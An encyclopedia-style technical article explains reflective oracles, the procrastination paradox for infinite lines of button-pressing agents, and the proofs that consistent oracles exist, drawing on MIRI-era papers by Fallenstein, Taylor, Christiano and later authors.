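# Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox

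## The button problem and the difficulty of predicting oneself

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of computer programs, including programs that consult the same device. Researchers in game theory and theoretical computer science use it to model agents that reason about other agents as capable as themselves. The procrastination paradox is a decision problem on which such agents can fail. An endless line of agents all want someone to press a button, but each may leave it to a later agent, on reasoning that looks sound. If they all do, nobody ever presses it. An agent can only judge whether it is safe to wait if it can predict what the others will do, and a reflective oracle is one way to make that prediction.

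At each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on, without end, a different agent chooses whether to press a button. An agent's utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for it, is 1 if it or a later agent presses the button and 0 otherwise. Pressing does not lower utility, and pressing early is worth no more than pressing late. Jessica Taylor stated the problem in this form in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* (2015). *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives an earlier version with a single agent that lasts forever. If that agent does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The difference matters little, since each later version of the agent can count as another agent in the sequence.

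### Why each agent leaves the pressing to the next

In the single-agent version, the agent reasons roughly as follows. If I do not press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found an argument that somebody eventually presses it even if I wait again. Somebody presses it in both cases, so waiting does no harm. The agent therefore waits. The same argument is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares named the paradox after the person who always plans to do a piece of work later.

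Something has plainly gone wrong, because every agent ends up with utility 0 when any of them could have had 1 by pressing. Pressing is never worse than waiting, since it yields 1 whatever the others do, while waiting yields 1 only if a later agent presses. If agent 1 would press with probability 0.9 and no agent after it would press, waiting gives agent 0 an expected utility of 0.9, so agent 0 should press.

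Waiting is sometimes reasonable, though. If agent 5 is certain to press the button, agents 0 to 4 lose nothing by leaving it to agent 5, and a sensible theory should let them. In a line of ten agents, the last has nobody to rely on and must press, so the other nine are right to expect that the button will be pressed. An infinite line has no last agent, so each agent can rely on the next without any of them ever having to press.

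Taylor conceded in the discussion under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* that it would be easy to build an agent that presses the button at once and never thinks about its successors. But such an agent, Taylor added, lacks the ability to trust its successors, which the research aimed for. The motive came from work on machines that could rewrite their own programs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, assumes that its future versions will keep choosing the best action. A machine that might replace its own code cannot assume this, so it must treat its future versions as part of its environment and predict their behavior. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the task as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when they are far more intelligent than it is.

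An agent's decision rule determines what it needs to know about its successors. The agents in Taylor's version follow causal decision theory, which means they choose the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains the rule with a robot. Theensuing calculation replaces the signal from the robot's decision-making component with each available action in turn and considers what would happen in the rest of the world. For agent 0, the signal "press" leads to utility 1, and "wait" leads to an expected utility equal to the probability that a later agent presses.

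Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only the effects of its choice, not what the choice suggests about other agents. If every agent runs the same program, agent 0's waiting is strong evidence that agent 1 will wait too, but it does not cause agent 1 to wait. So agent 0 cannot infer "everybody will wait" from "I am about to wait", and it needs another way to predict what its successors will do.

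### Why programs cannot predict their equals

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. A program, in this literature, is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Agents can have access to each other's code, since a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that two programs can each contain the full text of the other. But running a program to predict it fails when each program does this to the next. Agent 0 runs agent 1's program to see whether it presses the button, agent 1's program runs agent 2's, and so on. None of these runs finishes, so agent 0 never reaches a decision.

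In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe a loop between two players, in which player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1 without end. They find a comic example in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about Westley.

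No general method can read the answer off the code without running it, as the game of Matching Pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same starting state, and each correctly predicts the other and plays to win. Every outcome has a loser, but that player would have foreseen the winner's choice and picked the other side of the coin. So at least one player must predict wrongly or never finish predicting. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot do so while taking part in the game.

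The difficulty arises even without a second player. Suppose a program calls a prediction routine to predict the program's own output, then returns the opposite. Any prediction the routine gives is false. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and it has the same shape as the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). An outside observer may still predict this program easily. The argument rules out only a predictor that gives definite, correct answers about every program, including programs that can call it.

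The agents in the button line run into a contradiction if they are lazy, even though they are not trying to outwit anyone. A lazy agent waits if it forecasts that a later agent will press, and presses if it forecasts that none will. Suppose that every agent is lazy and forecasts correctly. If nobody ever pressed, agent 0 would foresee this and press. So somebody presses; let it be agent 7. Agent 7 presses only because nobody after it will. But then nobody after agent 8 will press either, so agent 8 foresees this and presses, which contradicts agent 7's correct forecast. No pattern of pressing and waiting is therefore consistent with these assumptions. The contradiction does not arise for agents who press even when they don't need to. If lazy agents never press, each of them is acting on a false forecast that a later agent will.

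More computing power does not help if it comes in the usual form, such as a halting oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can call to answer a certain type of question in a single step, including questions that no program could settle by itself. The best-known example, the halting oracle, answers whether an ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program by asking whether it stops and, if it does, running it to get the result. But a player with a halting oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle's answers do not cover it. Fallenstein and colleagues make this point against the suggestion that the players in Matching Pennies could have halting oracles.

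A stronger oracle could answer questions about programs that use the first one, and a still stronger oracle could answer questions about programs that use the second, but each covers only the levels below its own. Two agents at the same level still cannot predict each other. The hierarchy doesn't solve the button problem either, because each agent would have to be at a higher level than its successor. An agent seven levels above ordinary programs can have a successor six levels above them, but the levels run out after seven steps, while the sequence of agents continues. AIXI has a similar limitation, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*. AIXI models its environment as an ordinary program but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI.

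### Forecasts in probabilities

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in Matching Pennies by letting players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.5. A Nash equilibrium assigns each player a strategy such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players toss a fair coin. Each player can then know the other's strategy without being able to exploit it, so a forecast that gives these probabilities remains correct even when the players know it.

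A forecast that influences its own outcome comes true only if it is a fixed point of the function from forecasts to outcomes, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. Suppose a radio station announces what share of drivers will take the bridge tomorrow, and an announcement of x leads a share 1 − x to take it. Announcing "everyone" or "no one" then produces the opposite result, and only an announcement of one half comes true. If the drivers instead copy what they expect others to do, so that an announcement of x leads a share x to take the bridge, every announcement comes true. When there are many fixed points, consistency alone does not determine which one the forecaster will pick or whether it is good for anybody.

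Classical game theory does not apply directly to the button line. It treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list one by one. Fallenstein and colleagues object that in the real world players are physical things, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds, and they wanted an agent that encounters other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. Wyeth and colleagues also question Nash equilibrium itself, because it is not clear why players who start with uncertain beliefs about each other should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

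A reflective oracle moves the randomness into the device that the programs consult. Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, explains that the oracle answers whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than some number p, and that it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. This solves the problem posed by the earlier contrary program, because the oracle can answer its question with a fair coin toss and be right. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know and share.

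Reflective oracles were developed at and around MIRI between 2013 and 2015. Christiano and Taylor worked out a similar oracle in April 2013, after a MIRI workshop. Another workshop that December led to Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox*, which describes a version of the button problem for agents that reason by proof. Christiano and others had designed a logic that uses probabilities in place of proofs, but Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reported in 2014 that almost the same paradox arises in it. Fallenstein then proposed, in an online research forum, a "truth predicate" that would let agents predict one another inside a formal logic. Christiano commented that Turing machines would work better than logic, and Fallenstein rebuilt the proposal on them over a series of posts, which jessicata collected in March 2015. A month later MIRI announced two papers, the game-theoretic one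 by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, and one by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor that used the oracle to build a variant of AIXI that can model environments containing reasoners as powerful as itself. Also in 2015, Taylor studied the button problem for agents with a reflective oracle and found the same problem as in Christiano's logic. The oracle may assign probability 0 to each agent pressing the button and probability 1 to somebody eventually pressing it, and agents who act on those probabilities never press it.

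## What a reflective oracle may answer

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilistic oracle machines, which Fallenstein and colleagues define as Turing machines with two extra instructions. One instruction flips a coin that lands heads with any rational probability the program specifies, and the other calls the oracle. Each call takes a machine M and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1, and returns a single bit, written O(M, p). The bit answers the query "does M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M runs with access to the same oracle. M can represent any yes-or-no event that a program can simulate. For example, if M runs agent 5 and returns 1 when agent 5 presses the button, the query is whether agent 5 presses the button with probability greater than p.

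Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and always returns 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such M and every threshold p:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, the query is a tie and neither condition applies. The oracle may then answer 0, answer 1, or choose between them at random with any probabilities. For a machine that returns 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle always answers 1 at the threshold 0.25 and always answers 0 at the threshold 0.5, but at 0.3 it may give either answer. An answer of 1 therefore shows only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 shows only that it is at most p.

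Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls are independent, even when they use the same machine and threshold. If the oracle settles a tie by tossing a fair coin, it tosses again for each call. An oracle can therefore be described completely by giving, for each pair (M, p), the probability that it answers 1.

The oracle would be a poor source of randomness for a player in Matching Pennies if its answers to repeated calls were not independent. Suppose player 1 picks heads or tails with a single oracle call. If repeating a call always gave the same answer, player 2 could make the same call, learn player 1's choice, and pick the opposite side. When calls are independent, player 2's answer gives no information about player 1's.

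### The liar machine

The liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.5) is the earlier contrary program with the oracle as its prediction routine. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would return 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making x = 1. If x were above 1/2, M would return 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making x = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, so the query is a tie and the oracle may answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

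Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective oracle must behave this way on the liar machine, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the same conclusion. The conditions alone let the oracle answer 1 with any probability at a tie, but here the machine's code fixes that probability. Other machines can force a value other than one half. For the machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7, since only then does M return 1 with probability 0.3.

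A program could also try to detect when the oracle is randomising. For a machine that always halts, two different answers to the same query reveal a tie, so a program M could call O(M, 0.5) twice, return 1 if the answers differ, and otherwise return the opposite of the shared answer. M returns 0 only when both answers are 1, so if the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as before, 1 − x² must equal 1/2, so x is about 0.71. The extra call changes the required probability, but a consistent one still exists. Wyeth and colleagues say the oracle avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument because it can give either answer at a tie, which keeps programs from determining a probability exactly.

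### From threshold answers to a sample

The oracle returns answers about thresholds, but a program that models another program often needs to imitate it, by producing an output that is 1 with the right probability. Running M is unsafe, since two programs that run each other never finish, but Fallenstein found a procedure that avoids it. In the digest by jessicata it goes under the name of "protecting" a query, and it works as follows:

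1. Call the oracle about M at the threshold 1/2, and toss a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. If it lands tails, keep the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1 if the answer was 1, or the lower half if it was 0. Call the oracle again at the midpoint of the remaining interval, toss the coin again, and continue in the same way.

Suppose M returns 1 with probability 5/8. The calls then go like this:

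| Call | Threshold | Oracle's answer | Probability of stopping at this call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 (a tie) | 0 or 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 and later | between 1/2 and 3/4 | the opposite of the answer at call 3 | 1/8 in total |

The third call is a tie, so the oracle may answer it either way. If it answers 1, the remaining interval runs from 5/8 to 3/4, so every later midpoint lies above 5/8 and all later answers are 0. If it answers 0, the interval runs from 1/2 to 5/8, so every later midpoint lies below 5/8 and all later answers are 1. The program stops at the third call with probability 1/8 and at some later call with probability 1/8, so one of these cases outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. With the 1/2 from the first call, the total probability of output 1 is 5/8, whichever answer the oracle gives at the tie.

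The procedure works for other probabilities because the oracle's successive answers are the binary digits of the probability that M returns 1. The program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on, matching the digits' place values. The number 5/8 is either 0.101000... or 0.100111... in binary, and the answer at the tie determines which expansion the oracle's answers give.

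A protected query halts with probability 1 even if the oracle is not reflective. The coin flips alone determine when it stops, so a faulty oracle can distort the output without prolonging the run. The query makes two calls on average, and the chance that it is still running after ten is 1 in 1,024.

Wyeth and colleagues give a variant that draws a random number between 0 and 1, one bit at a time, while using oracle calls to narrow the interval that contains M's probability. It outputs 1 once the random number is certain to lie below that interval, and 0 once it is certain to lie above. They stress that this kind of search uses only M's description and never simulates M. If each agent in the button line consults the oracle about its successor instead of running the successor's program, there is no endless chain of simulations, and every agent finishes.

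To estimate M's probability instead of drawing a sample, a program can leave out the coin and keep halving the interval. Ten calls locate the probability within an interval of width 1/1,024. A tie doesn't cause an error, because the true probability is then an endpoint of whichever half the program keeps.

### Machines that may never halt

So far M has always halted. The two conditions cannot be extended unchanged to machines that may run forever, because some machines would then have no consistent answer. For example, a machine W could call O(W, 0.5) repeatedly and return 1 as soon as it receives the answer 0. If the oracle has any chance of answering 0, W will eventually receive that answer, so W returns 1 with probability 1 and the oracle should always have answered 1. If the oracle always answers 1, W never returns, so its probability of returning 1 is 0 and the oracle should have answered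 0. Randomising the answer doesn't help, because W's probability of returning 1 can only be 0 or 1.

One early version of the reflective oracle, which jessicata summarises, answers 0 ("false") about any machine that does not halt under every possible oracle. W fails this test because it would run forever under an oracle that always answered 1. The actual oracle therefore answers 0, and W returns 1 after its first call. The oracle's answer is wrong if taken literally, but under this convention 0 may mean only that the machine failed the test.

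Under the early rule, unlike in the later versions, the oracle can test whether ordinary programs halt. To test a program T, one writes a second program that runs T and then returns 1, and queries the oracle about it at threshold 0. If T halts with probability 1, the second program returns 1 with probability 1 and the oracle answers 1. Otherwise, the second program's probability of halting is also below 1, and the oracle answers 0.

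But the rule also makes the oracle awkward to use, because anyone who wants useful answers about a program must make sure the program would halt even with a faulty oracle. Suppose a predictor picks a program at random, checks with the oracle that the program is safe, and runs it. A faulty oracle could report that a looping program is safe, so the predictor is not guaranteed to halt under every oracle, and the real oracle answers 0 to every query about it. Fallenstein got around this problem with protected queries, which halt under any oracle.

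Fallenstein dropped the halting requirement in *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), after an exchange with Christiano. Fallenstein and colleagues later stated the new rule for machines that return a single bit. The oracle must still answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, but the condition that forces it to answer 0 is now that M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For a machine that always halts, this is the same as the old condition. For other machines, it lets the oracle answer as though M returned 1 with some probability q between P(M returns 1) and 1 − P(M returns 0).

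Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle can assign the remaining 0.2 to either output or split it between them, so q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. It must therefore answer 1 at the threshold 0.4 and 0 at the threshold 0.8. For a machine that never halts, q can be anything from 0 to 1.

This rule does give W a consistent answer. The oracle always answers 1, so W keeps calling it forever and never returns. The rule then allows any q from 0 to 1, and the oracle's answers fit any q of at least 1/2. In effect, the oracle forecasts that W will probably return 1, and W never does because it keeps receiving that forecast. The oracle can make the same forecast about a program that searches the button line for a press, since that program also runs forever if nobody presses.

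Fallenstein's conditions help show why a loop leaves the oracle so much freedom. They relate the probabilities the oracle assigns to a machine to those it assigns after one more step of computation. If the next step is an ordinary calculation, the probabilities stay the same. If it is a fair coin toss between two states, they are the average of the probabilities for those states. A machine that halts eventually produces an output, and the conditions use that output to determine the probabilities at the start. But if a machine is stuck in a single state, its probability q only has to satisfy q = q, which is true for any value of q.

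Researchers also differ on how the oracle may answer inside the free range. Leike and colleagues let it randomise at any threshold there. In the example above, it could always answer 0 at 0.55 and always answer 1 at 0.65, even though no probability is both below 0.55 and above 0.65. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff q, with the oracle answering 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it. They call these "step reflective oracles". *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) adopts the same rule. Under either definition, if a machine always halts, the oracle may randomise only when the threshold equals the true probability.

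Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use the later kind of oracle to decide in general whether programs halt. Their proof relies on the existence of a reflective oracle that is limit computable, which means that a program can make guesses that converge on the oracle's answer probabilities, with no known bound on the error at any stage. If a program could decide halting with this oracle, it could also calculate those probabilities to any precision. It could then calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about the program itself at the threshold 1/2, and return 0 if that probability was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The program's output would not be random, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and the program would return the opposite, which is a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives only a random answer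 from the oracle and cannot calculate the probability behind it.

### Completing the missing probability

Recent papers call this filling-in "completion". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum both define a machine's completion as the distribution that gives the output 1 probability q and the output 0 probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, and each is at least the machine's actual probability of producing that output. A program can find q to any precision by halving the interval, as before. Adding the coin tosses gives a program that halts with probability 1 and returns 1 with probability q, even if the original machine never halts. Under Leike and colleagues' looser rule, there may be no single cutoff, so the search can end at a random point, and they use the average value of that point.

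Completion is most useful for predicting long sequences. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every program that might be producing the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs stop producing output after a few bits, so their predictions no longer add up to 1. Fallenstein designed the multi-bit version of the oracle for this kind of prediction. Each query is about whether the probability that a machine's output begins with a given string of bits is above some threshold. The coding of the answers is reversed, so 1 means that the probability is below the threshold. If a machine stops producing output, the oracle fills in a distribution over the bits that might have followed.

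Fallenstein later found that single-bit queries are enough. As jessicata explains, one can query the oracle about the next bit given the bits so far. Kusum's definition uses such queries, each made up of a machine, a history and a threshold. Multiplying the completed probabilities of successive bits gives the probability of a whole sequence. A predictor that averages over all machines with access to the oracle can then itself be such a machine, so it can appear among its own hypotheses. Kusum contrasts this with ordinary Solomonoff induction, where the best predictor in the usual class is not computable. Kusum adds that with a deterministic oracle, the best predictor in the corresponding class is not computable even using that oracle.

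A machine that chooses among more than two outputs needs a cutoff for each of them. Wyeth and colleagues require these cutoffs to add up to 1. Otherwise, the oracle could assign probability 0.9 to each of three actions when the machine never acts. Wyeth and colleagues treat any output outside the permitted set as a failure to halt, so the oracle also divides that output's probability among the permitted outputs.

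Completion depends on a program's code and not only on its behavior. The same oracle may give q = 0 for one program that runs forever and q = 1 for another, even though the two behave identically. Wyeth and colleagues also show that if a machine never halts, whatever the oracle answers, then for every possible completion there is a reflective oracle that gives it.

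## Why a consistent oracle exists, and why there are many

The liar machine and the other contrary machines above each have a consistent answer. But an oracle must satisfy its conditions for every machine at once. Changing the answer about one machine changes the behavior of every machine that queries the oracle about it, which changes the correct answers about those machines too. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle satisfies all the conditions together. Their proof treats a complete set of answers as a single point in a space of possible answers, and shows that this space contains a fixed point.

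### The oracle as a fixed point

Two functions describe a candidate oracle. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 about machine M at threshold p, and eval(M) is the probability it assigns to M returning 1. A candidate may combine any values of the two functions.

The proof defines a map f from each candidate to the set of candidates that answer correctly about it. A new pair (query′, eval′) belongs to f(query, eval) if it follows these rules:

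- If eval(M) is greater than p, query′(M, p) is 1. If eval(M) is less than p, it is 0. If they are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
- If M's next step is an ordinary calculation that leads to state N, eval′(M) equals eval(N).
- If M's next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, eval′(M) is the average of eval over the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. For an oracle call, query supplies those probabilities.
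- If M halts with output 1 or 0, eval′(M) equals that output. If it halts with anything else, eval′(M) is arbitrary.

A "machine" here includes the current contents of its memory, so the state after one step counts as another machine.

For the liar machine, M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), one possible candidate has query(M, 0.5) = 0.9 and eval(M) = 0.4. Since 0.4 is below the threshold, a correct response has query′(M, 0.5) = 0. If the candidate has the right values for the two halting states, the response also has eval′(M) = 0.1, because M returns 1 only when the oracle answers 0. The candidate is therefore not a correct response to itself, which would require both values to be 0.5.

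A candidate that belongs to its own set of correct responses is a fixed point of f, and it gives a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of computation steps, T. They show that eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0 within T steps. This is trivial for T = 0, and the averaging rules extend it from each T to the next. If M always halts, the two bounds converge to the probability that M returns 1 as T grows. If M may run forever, a gap remains between the bounds, and the oracle can assign M any value in that gap.

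The rules describe only one step at a time so that each is an equation in a few probabilities that stays true when those probabilities change gradually. Defining eval′(M) as the actual probability that M returns 1 when the oracle behaves according to query would lose this property, because that probability can jump. For example, the machine W from the previous section, which keeps calling the oracle until it receives a 0, returns 1 with certainty if the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.999, but never returns if that probability is exactly 1.

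### What the fixed-point theorem requires

For the liar machine, a graph shows why a fixed point exists. The horizontal axis is the probability x that the oracle answers 1, and the vertical axis is the correct response. The response is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 when x is above 1/2. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal line on which the response equals x. Neither of these horizontal pieces meets that line. At x = 1/2 the query is a tie, so every response from 0 to 1 is correct. These responses form a vertical segment that joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

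Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to any finite number of dimensions, and Ky Fan extended it in 1952 to infinitely many. Proving that the oracle exists requires Fan's version, because there are infinitely many machines and thresholds. Fan's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the space is convex and compact, each set of responses is non-empty and convex, and the graph of the map is closed.

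A space is convex if every mixture of two of its points also belongs to it. The points here are lists of probabilities, and any mixture of two such lists is also a list of probabilities. If the oracle could not randomize its answers, each entry for a query would have to be 0 or 1, and most mixtures would fall outside the space.

Compactness ensures that no sequence of points can approach a limit that the space lacks. For example, the map that sends x to (x + 1)/2 moves every number below 1 closer to 1, and it has a fixed point only if the space includes 1. Each probability in the proof lies between 0 and 1 inclusive, which is a compact range. By Tychonoff's theorem, combining any number of compact ranges gives a compact space.

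Every candidate has at least one correct response because the rules never conflict. A threshold cannot be both above and below eval(M), and each machine has only one next step. The correct responses also form a convex set, because the permitted values for each query are 0 alone, 1 alone, or the whole range from 0 to 1. If the oracle could choose either 0 or 1 at a tie but could not randomise, the vertical segment in the liar machine's graph would shrink to its two endpoints, and the fixed point would disappear.

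The graph is closed if correct responses remain correct in the limit. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a sequence of candidates converges to one with eval(M) = 0.6. From some point on, the candidates' values of eval(M) also exceed 0.5, so the responses are all 1, and so is their limit. If eval(M) converges to exactly 0.5, any limit of the responses is acceptable because the query is a tie in the limit. If the oracle had to answer 0 at ties, as a literal reading of "greater than p" requires, the graph would not be closed. The correct response would be 1 for candidates with eval(M) = 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but 0 for their limit.

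Checking sequences in this way is not enough in every infinite-dimensional space. It is enough here because, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, there are only countably many machines and thresholds, which gives the space a suitable notion of distance. They also extend the proof to machines with more than two outputs. For these, eval(M) is a probability distribution over outputs, so the proof has to confirm that the averaging rules produce probabilities that add up to 1. They do, since an average of distributions is a distribution. If players have different sets of actions, Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle for all the sets. Separate oracles don't work, because they would have to answer questions about each other.

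### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for any oracle O, even a faulty one, and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that meets the reflection conditions on every query in R and answers all other queries exactly as O does. The basic existence theorem is the special case where R contains every query. The proof of the general result needs only one more rule, that query′ copies O outside R. A single constant value forms a convex set and is preserved under limits, so the fixed-point theorem still applies.

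The answers fixed in advance need not be true. For example, we can require the oracle always to answer 1 about the liar machine at threshold 0.5. The liar machine then always returns 0, which makes that answer wrong, but the theorem still guarantees an oracle whose answers to all other queries are correct given this behavior. At threshold 0.4, the oracle correctly answers 0 about the liar machine.

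For the oracle to be reflective everywhere, the fixed answers must be correct. Wyeth and colleagues describe a case where this is easy to check, in which a group of machines makes oracle calls only about machines in the group. If the fixed answers are correct for every machine in the group, they stay correct when the other answers are filled in, because those other answers cannot change how the group behaves. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis. Fallenstein gives a more general test for the multi-bit oracle: a partial set of answers extends to a reflective oracle if every oracle containing those answers has a correct response that also contains them.

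The copycat machine C = O(C, 0.5) shows that more than one oracle can be consistent. C queries the oracle on whether C returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, C always returns 1, and if it always answers 0, C always returns 0, so either answer is correct. The oracle can also answer with a fair coin toss, because C then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomize when the probability equals the threshold. C queries the oracle only about itself, so each of these three options extends to a reflective oracle.

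Mixing these three options does not always produce another reflective oracle. An oracle that answered 1 about C with probability 0.7 would make C return 1 with probability 0.7, but it would then have to answer 1 every time. So the set of reflective oracles is not convex, even though the set of correct responses to any one candidate is.

The theorem therefore guarantees at least one fixed point, but it does not determine how many there are or how to choose among them. The rules of f take no account of any agent's goals. If C represented an agent for whom returning 1 was much better than returning 0, an oracle that made it return 0 would still meet every condition. The same freedom makes it possible to fix an oracle's forecasts about the agents in the button line and then fill in the rest.

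There are uncountably many reflective oracles. Adding irrelevant instructions to C produces infinitely many copycats, each of which queries the oracle only about itself. The answer for each copycat can be 0 or 1, independently of the others, so any infinite sequence of bits appears in the answers of some reflective oracle. The sequence could record which ordinary programs halt, and a program with that oracle could look up the answers. This is compatible with Leike and colleagues' result about halting, which rules out only a single method that works with every reflective oracle.

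### Reading an oracle off a finite game

For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a more elementary proof that also shows how to find the answers. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines in it make only queries from the set. No machine may make more than some fixed number B of oracle calls, whatever answers it receives. For n queries, they constructed a game with n(2B + 1) players, who each choose 0 or 1. In any Nash equilibrium of this game, n of the players choose 1 with probabilities that a reflective oracle can use for its answers.

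For example, the machine from the previous section detects randomising by calling the oracle twice on the same query, so its game has five players.

The main player's probability s of choosing 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering 1. Two copy players represent the machine's two calls to the oracle. The main player receives the threshold, 1/2, for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives what the machine would return if the copy players' actions were the oracle's answers, which is 0 if both chose 1 and 1 otherwise. If each copy player also chooses 1 with probability s, the main player's expected payoff for choosing 1 is 1 − s². At equilibrium this must equal 1/2, so s is about 0.71, as before. The game needs two copy players because the calls are independent, so one player's action could not represent both.

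The two remaining players, called auxiliary players, force the copy players to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. Each plays a variant of Matching Pennies against one copy player. The copy player receives a payoff of 1 if it matches its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player receives a payoff of 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not. If the copy player chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best by always choosing 0. The copy player would then also do best by always choosing 0, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. The same argument rules out choosing 1 less often, so the probabilities must be equal.

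Larger sets of queries work the same way. If the number of calls is bounded, a machine's probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, and the copy players supply enough independent draws to reproduce that polynomial as a payoff. A set of 100 queries with at most three calls each gives a game with 700 players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's answers. Conversely, agents who choose with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, as the next section explains.

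But the construction does not give the full oracle, because the theorem doesn't cover protected queries, which have no upper limit on their number of calls. The theorem covers a line of ten agents who each make one call, but not an endless line, which leads to infinitely many queries.

### How hard an oracle is to compute

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any desired precision. Leike and colleagues note that this follows from an argument similar to their proof about halting. Letting the program toss coins doesn't help, because if a randomising program always halted and gave the oracle's answers with the right probabilities, another program could calculate those probabilities by going through the possible coin tosses.

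The fixed-point proof gives no procedure for finding a reflective oracle, so it seemed possible that all such oracles were far from computable. But Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. They list all the queries and search for better and better approximations. At stage k, an approximation covers the first k queries and gives each answer probability as a multiple of 1/2^k.

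The search tests each approximation by running the machines in those k queries for k steps. If a machine does not finish in time or makes a query outside the list, that run counts as producing no output. The test also allows for rounding errors in the answer probabilities, so it never overestimates how likely an output is. An approximation fails if a machine already returns 1 with probability greater than p but the approximation does not answer 1 with certainty for that machine and p, or if it makes the corresponding mistake about the output 0. If it passes, the search looks for a finer approximation that covers one more query and changes the earlier answers by no more than 1/2^(k+1). If none passes, the search backtracks.

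Suppose a machine counts to a million and then returns 0. Early on, the search may set the oracle's answer about this machine at threshold 0.5 to 1, since nothing contradicts that answer yet. The search finds the error only after about a million stages. It must then return to a much earlier stage, because the permitted changes are too small to turn a 1 into a 0.

Each stage has only finitely many possible approximations, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The approximation at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, and the sequence converges to a reflective oracle. But no one can tell during the search whether an answer is final, because a machine that is still running may later contradict it. Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computing program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. A program with a halting oracle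 could avoid branches of the search that die out, since it could identify them by asking whether a particular computation halts.

Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof of existence, but it still depends on the earlier proof. To show that the search never runs out of approximations, they take a reflective oracle, which the fixed-point theorem provides, and round its answers at each stage. Wyeth and colleagues use the same strategy for larger sets of outputs, adding tests for the cutoffs that their stricter definition requires.

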